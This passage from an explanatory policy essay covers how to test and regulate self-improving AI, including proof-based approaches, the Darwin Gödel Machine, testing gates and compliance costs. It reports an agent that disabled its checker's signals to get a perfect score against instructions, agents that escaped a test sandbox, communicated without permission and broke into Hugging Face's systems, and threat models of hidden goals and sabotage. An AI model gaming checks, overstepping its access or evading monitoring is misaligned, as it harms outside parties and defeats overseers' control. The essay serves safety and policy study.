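2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself.
3. Combining this with our assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then P". But that statement is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves P.

This means agent A's general argument for trusting B works only for actions that A itself can already prove safe, which defeats much of the purpose of building B.

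A could use a theory stronger than T, with an extra axiom that T is reliable. Its successor B would then have to use T, and B's successor would need a still weaker theory. An agent that began with ten such axioms, each asserting that the theory before it is reliable, could approve only ten generations of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in simple settings, but they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve changes to itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that their paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

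*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the second agent, B, think but not act. The first agent, A, then has to approve only particular actions, not everything B might ever conclude. This suggests a limit on the Löb obstacle, because if B gives A a complete proof that one action is safe, A can check it line by line without first assuming that everything T proves is true.

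A regulator could demand a safety proof for each new version of a system, but the check would have to be repeated every time. Löb's theorem is a problem for a system that wants to certify all its successors in advance using the same theory they will use. It doesn't stop people from certifying those successors with a stronger theory, provided they accept its axioms.

More recent work avoids the obstacle by giving up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that if an agent chooses its whole plan at once and its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves rewriting itself. This is because, for any plan that includes a rewrite, another plan leads to the same behaviour without one.

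They find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at the start never has to trust a later version of itself. They also prove a result for agents that choose one action at a time, but it relies on an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent's separate choices already fit together well. They think these theorems are far from giving practical advice. Even a perfect result of this kind would show only that an agent's goals were stable, and stability is undesirable if the goals are harmful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) seeks only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

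### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used benchmarks instead of proof to judge each change. The paper argues that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved to help. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how developers trained each agent's underlying model.

Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, so the system improves only the software around it. Each round has four steps.

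1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants.
2. That agent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new version attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well it attempts more, up to 200 on one of the benchmarks.
4. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

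Keeping the weaker versions helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, among other things, to replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

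These gains came from more than learning one benchmark's quirks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

Testing worked as a way to improve an agent where proof would have been hopeless, but it is a much weaker way to certify one. A few hundred tasks can't rule out rare failures, and the benchmarks measured coding ability, not safety. Zhang and colleagues relied on other precautions for safety, such as isolated computing environments, time limits and a record of every change.

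Adding safety to the score might not solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for stopping the language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by disabling the signals that the check relied on, without fixing the problem. It did this despite instructions to leave those signals alone, and without access to the checking code. Such cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

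Moser and colleagues prove that no fully automatic gate can judge every update correctly. Someone can always write an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate random doesn't help, and keeping it secret only makes such an update harder to write. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

Like Rice's theorem, this result depends on unlimited running time. With a time limit and a finite list of updates, a gate can correctly identify every update that raises a measured score. But a higher score can hide a loss of ability. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks but scores zero because it is too slow to finish any within the benchmark's time limit. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates it scores five, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten.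 This can happen even when the gate works correctly and nobody cheats. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its own rules for selecting agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with more freedom, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If a regulator had certified that procedure, the certificate would be out of date as soon as the system changed the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A certifier might want a similar measure, since a harmless agent can have dangerous descendants.

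### Guaranteed safe AI

Proof could also come from outside the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most dangerous systems provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three parts.

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
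- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They compare AI testing to bridge building before engineers had good theories. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They put a standardised set of tests at level 2 on their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered.

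The verifier no longer looks like the hardest part. In 2024 it looked like a major obstacle, because formal proofs about software took so much expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over this work, and AI can now write very large machine-checked proofs. People don't need to understand these proofs, because they can rely on a proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. Large neural networks may still resist proof, since a true statement about billions of numbers may not have a manageable proof.

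The specification and the world model get harder to write as the task gets broader. The first three rows of this table are based on examples from the proposal, and the last applies the same idea to self-improvement.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program into another language | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws | The allowed inputs and what an attacker can do |
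| Drive a car | A ranked set of driving rules | Roads, weather and other road users |
| Diagnose illness | Accurate diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and its surroundings |
| Design a more capable AI | The successor and its own successors do no serious harm | Anything those systems might affect |

Harm is hard to define, and a simpler substitute can fail badly once a capable system optimises for it. Hibbard's 2003 rule was such a substitute. A verifier could correctly prove that a machine obeyed the rule even as the machine filled the world with the smiling mannequins Yudkowsky described.

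Critics also object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

over n steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. An AI that runs a research programme for months will take many more steps than that, so the guarantee would soon be worth little unless the model were extraordinarily accurate.

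They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But a plan needs good predictions about only one course of events, while a proof of safety has to cover every course the system might take. The people who have to approve the AI's own model may also be unable to understand it.

People are particularly hard to model. The proposal is to allow for a range of human behaviour and prove that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. This avoids the need to predict exactly what people will do, but if the range is too wide, almost nothing will count as safe. For example, no moving car would count as safe if the range included any pedestrian jumping in front of it at any moment.

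Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That would help a regulator, because outside experts can challenge a written assumption more easily than a developer's general confidence in its tests.

Proof is most promising for narrow claims. The proposal's examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and a chip with a remote off switch. For a self-improving AI, the best candidates for proof may be claims about the ordinary software around the model. A developer might prove that no new version can run without a human signature, or that the version in use is the one the testers examined. These claims don't require a definition of harm, but they do require a model of the hardware,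 since attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they ran on. A proof that every new version needs a signature also doesn't show that the person signing understands what that version will do.

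## Does a check before release come too late?

A test just before release can come too late for a model that speeds up AI research, because the model does this inside the company, often for weeks or months before release. Outsiders usually don't know the model exists during that time, and some models are never released. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a test just before release is early enough, because patients can't follow the advice until they can use the chatbot.

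### Danger inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying on checks made just before release. Crash tests and drug trials work well before sale because most of the danger comes from customers using the product, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist, even if nobody runs the model. Employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers.

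METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still wanted them to test before release, which it considered necessary but not sufficient.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report for the safety research group Apollo Research, explains why companies might keep their best models to themselves. Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company may gain more from using a model that can do their work than from selling it. Using the model internally would also help the leading company stay ahead, and releasing less would reveal less to rivals. If companies did keep their best models internal, a test before release would examine only their second-best ones.

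That hasn't fully happened, since companies still sell very strong models. But in November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored about seven points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's own index.

Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes in particular. A model that hides its real goals might do research on its successors, gaining access and computing power as its job grows. Or a company might secretly speed up its research until it had enough power to threaten democratic government. A capability test could give outsiders some warning of the secret speed-up, but finding hidden goals requires an alignment test. They recommend checking for hidden goals before internal use, restricting who may use the model, and telling selected officials what it can do. These recommendations are for companies, not legislators.

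The version of a model that staff use may also differ from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Companies may also let internal models edit company code or start training runs. A test of the finished product would reveal little about how the same model behaves with fewer restrictions and more access.

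### The test can be the dangerous part

Testing earlier raises an old problem, because measuring how fast a system can improve itself requires letting it try, and the danger begins with that attempt.

Engineers could avoid this if they could calculate a safe running time. If they knew that a program needed at least ten hours to become more capable than its makers, they could run it for one hour and switch it off. But they would need a theory of how fast such programs improve, and they would have to run some of the programs to gather data. Knowing the average rate wouldn't be enough, because improvement can come in jumps and one unusual program might improve much faster than the rest.

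The puzzle is less serious for current models, because testers don't have to start a full cycle of self-improvement. They can give a model separate research tasks in an isolated environment and measure how well it does. This is reasonably safe as long as the isolation holds.

In July 2026, a capability test itself led to a break-in. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and it had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its products so that it could see the models' full ability. Agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

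OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives a fuller account. The model behind most of the activity was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nobody told it to attack another company. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate. They pooled their efforts, though some refused to take part. OpenAI blames several things, including training that had rewarded similar cheating. It also blames the agents' reluctance to give up on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

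One warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't learn how significant this was, so they fixed the immediate faults and testing resumed. OpenAI's security alerts flagged the activity on 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

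A compulsory test before release wouldn't have prevented any of this, because there was no release to trigger it. A law that only required more hacking tests could make such incidents more likely, unless it also required secure places to run them. A test of the normal product could also have been misleading, because OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

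An earlier check might have worked, because when OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to get around the rules had become more common as training went on. The incident shows that a model can do serious damage to outsiders during the stage that most laws treat as private. It wasn't self-improvement, though, since the agents were trying to pass a test rather than build a successor.

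OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

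Politicians reacted quickly. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent incidents a warning shot. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. However, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report incidents only if they happened outside "structured testing", so the bill would probably have exempted the incident its sponsors cited. This may be because it was drafted before the incident became public. Lehane has since supported a rule that would require developers to notify any organisation whose security their models breach, even during an evaluation.

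### Five places for a gate

A gate is a point in development that a system may not pass until a stated check is complete. It could go in any of five places.

| Gate | What a tester can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plans, security and forecasts | There is no model to test |
| During training | Saved copies of the unfinished model | Its abilities and behaviour may change before training ends |
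| Before internal deployment | The finished model, with the tools staff will give it | Outsiders can't see whether the company waited |
| Before it helps build a successor | The model with access to research code and training systems | The company has to separate this from other internal use |
| Before public release | The product and its safeguards | The model may already have sped up research |

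ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes requiring developers to get a licence before training any model with more than 10^25 operations, and to submit a plan for reducing the model's risks and shutting it down. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* supports early rules because a dangerous model can leak even if its developer decides not to release it. But nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce, so a check before training is better suited to judging whether a company could contain a dangerous model than whether the model will be dangerous.

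Testers can examine saved copies of the model during training and look for trends like those OpenAI found too late. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A regulator could require the same, though it would have to place staff inside the company or rely heavily on the company's records.

An AI company's first users are often its own researchers, but the check before internal deployment can still be separate from the check before a model helps build its successor, depending on what the model is allowed to do. After a modest check, a company could let the model suggest code that an engineer then reads, because mistakes are fairly easy to catch. It could require much stronger evidence before letting the model start training runs or change the tests its successor will face, since a mistake there could affect every later model.

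In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new AI rules but thinks checking a model before it helps develop its successor is one of the more practical ideas. He doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to reverse the usual order by requiring three to nine months of public use before a developer can use a model for research. This requirement would prevent a company from gaining a secret lead, but it would expose the public to the model first. Public use also wouldn't show how the model behaves with access to a laboratory's training systems.

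A big advantage of requiring the check before release is that everyone can see a release. If a company starts using a new model internally without the required test, a regulator may never find out. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed on-site inspectors for their own companies. Without inspectors, a check before internal use would depend mostly on the company's honesty and on employees willing to report violations.

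For self-improvement, the most important check is the one before a model helps build its successor, because it comes directly before the use that people fear. A test before release is still needed because it is the last chance to stop dangerous help from reaching millions of customers.

### OpenAI's gate for Astra

OpenAI already has something close to an internal gate. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so staff can't start using the model until it has passed. The Michael Dukakis Institute adds that there was a restricted period before Astra became available inside the company as a coding agent. Lehane presents the gate as the company's own practice, separate from what OpenAI asked Congress to require, though some press reports listed it among those requests.

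OpenAI based one of its alignment tests for Astra on the July incident. Models faced very hard hacking tasks but could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model might also behave well because it recognised the test, and OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

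Another OpenAI model shows why developers should keep checking a model after it passes such a gate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on long, difficult tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Internal use was therefore dangerous, but it was also how the company found the problem. A sensible gate would allow use in stages, starting with a few closely monitored users with limited permissions before adding more users.

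A voluntary gate is weak because the company can remove it. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also decides what counts as passing. It deserves credit for delaying Astra at real cost, but it did so weeks after a very public embarrassment, when the pressure to be careful was unusually strong.

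A law that copied this gate would have to specify what opens it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the pause that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. She has a point. Under a fixed 30-day delay, a company could eventually go ahead with a model that had failed every test, and a company whose model passed them all in a week would still have to wait.

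### How quickly does a result go out of date?

Even a gate in the right place checks a model only once. If the best models' time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, they grow over t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

The table applies this to a best time horizon of 27 hours, and lists a rule or proposal that works on each timescale.

| Time since the check | Growth | Best time horizon | Rule with this interval |
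|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours | Longest early access under the federal executive order |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | Summaries of internal risk under the FRONTIER Act |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | Verifiers' reports under the FRONTIER Act |
| 1 year | 10 times | 272 hours | Independent audits in Illinois |

An old test result may still be accurate for the model that was tested, but the company has probably moved on to another. A month-long review adds little to this problem, because time horizons at the frontier grow by only about a fifth in that time. But a company audited every January could be using models by December with nearly ten times the time horizon of any the auditor examined.

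A regulator could set the date of the next test by how close the last result came to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours. If a company's best model scores 10 hours, its successors would need two doublings to reach the threshold, which would take about seven months. If it scores 27 hours, they would need only about two months. These dates assume that the trend holds, but self-improvement would break it. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, scores would grow about 100-fold in a year instead of tenfold. The regulator should therefore test well before the calculated date.

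Testing on set dates isn't enough on its own, because a company can change a model the day after it passes. Kwon and Casper found little in the rules about such changes. In the European Union, a developer has to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. California and New York require regular summaries of internal use but don't specify which changes require an update between summaries.

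A better rule would list the events that require a new test.

- The developer trains the model further. Centre for Future Generations cites research in which people removed a model's safety training for as little as $200.
- The model gets new tools or permissions, especially access to training systems.
- The developer lets it work for much longer, or lets many copies work together. In July, agents achieved more by pooling their work than any of them could have alone.
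- Someone finds a better way to bring out the abilities of similar models.
- The model takes over research decisions that people used to make.
- The model, or a close relative, causes an incident or a near miss.

The rule should compare each version with the last one that had a full test, not just the one before it. Suppose a company makes 20 updates, each of which raises a model's time horizon by 5%. No single update looks important, but together they raise it by a factor of about 2.7. The exception in Europe's Code of Practice for models similar to ones already considered safe could create the same problem if companies applied it repeatedly.

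Full tests after every small update would be impractical. A company could instead run a short automatic test each time and call in the outside testers when the total change passed a set limit. For a system that changed every hour, even this might be too slow. Its developer would have to rely on continuous monitoring and the ability to restore an earlier version.

### Should governments limit self-improvement instead?

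Some campaigners think tests and gates are too permissive. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, more than 20 organisations backed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They want a common threshold verified by independent experts, and an authority that can make developers demonstrate safety, including for internal use. A few days later, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute called for pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged.

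In November, the Future of Life Institute supported a public condemnation of Anthropic. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said Anthropic should stop its drive towards self-improvement and push for a binding law that would make its competitors stop too. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

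The case for a limit is strongest if tests are weak. If no available test can show that a self-improving system is safe, official approval could make people overconfident, and it would be wiser not to start. OpenAI partly agrees, as Lehane says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. The dispute is largely about whether the companies themselves should decide when it is safe.

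Lorica objects that nobody has defined self-improvement clearly enough to ban it. He asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. The problem is serious in ControlAI's proposal, which says that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Read literally, this would forbid a coding assistant to fix a bug in a training script. It would also halt most current work at Anthropic, where Claude writes the great majority of the code. ControlAI may well want that, but a legislator who voted for the ban to stop a runaway process might not expect it to have these effects.

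A narrow definition, by contrast, may cover too little. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes self-improvement only when it is "fully-automated" and nobody has the means to monitor and halt it. A company could avoid this definition by having one employee approve each new generation. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson at the Institute for Security and Technology, considers how to separate routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

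This objection defeats a general ban on self-improvement, but not every limit. Legislators can set a speed limit without a perfect definition of dangerous driving. They could also forbid specific acts, such as letting an AI system start a training run above a certain size without a named person's approval, or letting it change the monitoring of its successor. Inspectors could check company records for both. Such rules would miss some dangerous research and forbid some harmless work, but companies would know what they had to do.

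An international limit would be much harder to enforce. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a pause that companies could verify, but conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", Verdict reports. Companies would also need an agreed threshold and somebody with the authority to call the pause, and The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that neither exists. In July, more than a thousand AI insiders signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools that would make it possible to slow down later. They weren't asking anyone to stop immediately, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

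Most of these campaigners want a limit that ends once self-improvement is safe, so somebody would eventually have to decide whether it was. That decision would depend on the same imperfect evidence as a gate, including alignment tests, monitoring records and outside investigations. While the evidence is inconclusive, a limit makes the company wait, whereas a rule that only requires it to take a test and publish the result lets it carry on. A gate that withheld approval until a regulator found the evidence convincing would do much the same as a limit, and it would only require a definition of the uses of a model that need approval, not of self-improvement in general.

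## What would compulsory testing cost, and when is it worth it?

Testing a frontier model is cheap compared with building one. Delays and mistakes are bigger drawbacks, and they depend mostly on how legislators design the rule.

### Running the tests

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost in drug regulation is the experiments a company must run before the agency decides, rather than the decision itself. One thorough test of a frontier model might have the following rough budget, assuming skilled work costs $150 an hour and using quantities from METR's and AISI's work.

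| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours | 3,200 hours | $0.5 million |
| An outside investigation inside the company | 2.5 people for 11 weeks | $0.2 million |
| Computing | 3 million runs at $10 each | $30 million |

The total is about $31 million, or just under 1% of what the smallest "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends on AI in a year. Most tests would need far fewer than three million runs. But if time horizons grow tenfold in a year, timing two people on each of 50 suitable tasks would take 32,000 hours and cost about $5 million. Testers could share that cost by using the same human results for every company's models.

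Companies can easily afford this, but the US government's testing center, CAISI, can't. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the budget of CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a third of the computing bill in the table. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a figure of $11 million and shows a request for $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, part of which would go to studying Chinese models and promoting American AI abroad.

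Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. DSIT, the government department that runs it, plans to cut its budget to £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030, while testing models becomes more expensive. The European Union has bought outside help instead. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, one of which covers loss of control.

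Testers may need secure access to a model's weights or to classified tasks, which adds to the cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. It says another assessor would add time and expense, but that both are manageable.

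### Paperwork

No official estimate of compliance costs covers a compulsory capability test for frontier models. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Those figures exclude developers' costs. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) gives the same figures for an earlier version of the bill that also required yearly audits from 2030. Developers would have hired the auditors themselves, so a legislature looking only at its own budget could have added the audits and seen almost no change. New York has gone further in moving costs to companies. Under an amendment to the RAISE Act, as summarised by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, large developers pay for the office that oversees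 them.

Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards for each "high-risk" system, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. These systems include software for hiring or credit decisions, and the Act regulates them separately from frontier models. The Code of Practice for frontier models gives no cost estimate, and says only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources".

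A rule's total cost can depend more on how many companies it covers than on how much each must spend. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* cites California's estimate for a rule requiring businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. The work for each business was modest, at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, but the first-year total came to between $89 million and $354 million because the rule covered so many businesses. Suppose a frontier rule cost each company a hundred times the German start-up figure, or $60 million. With five companies, the total would be $300 million, within California's range, and each could pay its share from a research budget of billions.

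### What does a month cost?

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that ordinary customers may wait longer than the government's 30 days under the federal executive order, because public release usually follows a further phase for "trusted partners". The 90-day draft lasted only a few days. Politico reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks opposed it, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) says President Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in competition with Chinese models.

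Suppose a new model would bring in $6 billion a year more than the one it replaces. A 30-day wait would then cost its developer about $0.5 billion, and a 90-day wait about $1.5 billion. Either is many times the cost of the test itself. Society loses less than the developer if customers use a rival's model in the meantime, but more if users would have gained much more from the new model than they paid for it.

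Some of those users are defenders. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a power company fix its software before criminals attack it. But under the order, trusted partners, including companies that run critical infrastructure, wait while the government tests the model. That month is dangerous if attackers already have something comparable, though if they don't, the wait also keeps the new model away from them. Giving defenders access during the tests would avoid most of this loss, and I see little reason other than secrecy to make them wait until the tests are finished.

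Delay also depends on how many testers there are. If five companies each release four major models a year, and each review takes one team a month, a single team can finish 12 of the 20 reviews. After a year, a newly submitted model would wait eight months. A second team would clear the queue. Even with 25 people at $500,000 each, that team would cost $12.5 million a year, less than the developer in the example loses in one day of waiting.

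### Lives lost to late approval, and lives saved by it

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on the effects of waiting. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Dale Gieringer estimated that delays in American drug approval caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that the stricter rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade.

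A later study, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), examined the effects of a change in the law. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. The study calculated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Because the FDA kept its veto throughout, this supports paying for more testers as much as it supports testing less.

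The best-known example on the other side is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model once CAISI misses its deadline, and it would give a reviewer no such way to extend the deadline.

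Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI. A patient with an untreatable disease gets nothing while a drug is delayed, whereas someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. They lose only the difference between the two, and only until the next model arrives. But one AI model can contribute to many medicines, so a long delay could cause deaths that nobody would be able to count.

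Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because people harmed by a bad approval can testify to Congress, while those harmed by a late one rarely know it. The developers waiting on AI testers, by contrast, know what each day of delay costs them, and in May 2026 a few well-connected executives reportedly helped stop a 90-day rule before anyone signed it.

### Large companies, small companies and open weights

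Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. After Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, according to *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023). OpenAI's reported support for the 90-day draft is consistent with the suspicion that leading companies welcome rules their challengers can't afford, but it is also consistent with OpenAI's stated beliefs.

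The usual reply is that a law can be limited to rich companies, as California's and New York's mostly are. New York also exempts academic research at universities (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). In California, a developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue one only has to produce a shorter report. This reply works for most start-ups, but less well for a company growing quickly towards $500 million in revenue, and it leaves a gap for a dangerous model from a small laboratory.

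Compulsory testing is harder for open-weight developers. Anyone can retrain a published model, so testers have to estimate what other people could turn it into, and the developer can't limit the first release to a few customers. A stricter test is reasonable because nobody can recall the weights. But these developers often earn little from the model, and a Chinese competitor could publish similar weights without taking the American test. An approval rule could then remove American open models from the market without reducing the risk much.

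### Does testing help rivals abroad?

AI companies argued that compulsory tests before release would slow American innovation and make them lose ground to competitors, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. How much ground they would lose depends on the stage at which the test takes place.

A 30-day test before public release makes every product a month late, but the company can keep using the model for research, so its research doesn't fall further behind with each release. If a model must pass the test before it can help build its successor, the delays add up. Suppose each generation takes three months and the test adds one. The company would then move at three-quarters of its former speed, and an eight-month lead over a foreign rival that still took three months per generation would be gone in 32 months.

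So the required test that matters most for self-improvement is also the one that sets a company back most in a race. The example is pessimistic, because the company could keep working with its older, approved models during the test, and a one-week review would set it back far less than a one-month review. Rivals may also face limits, such as a shortage of chips. Still, a legislature that wants this test has a strong reason to pay for fast testers and to seek a similar rule abroad.

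### Who is independent enough to test?

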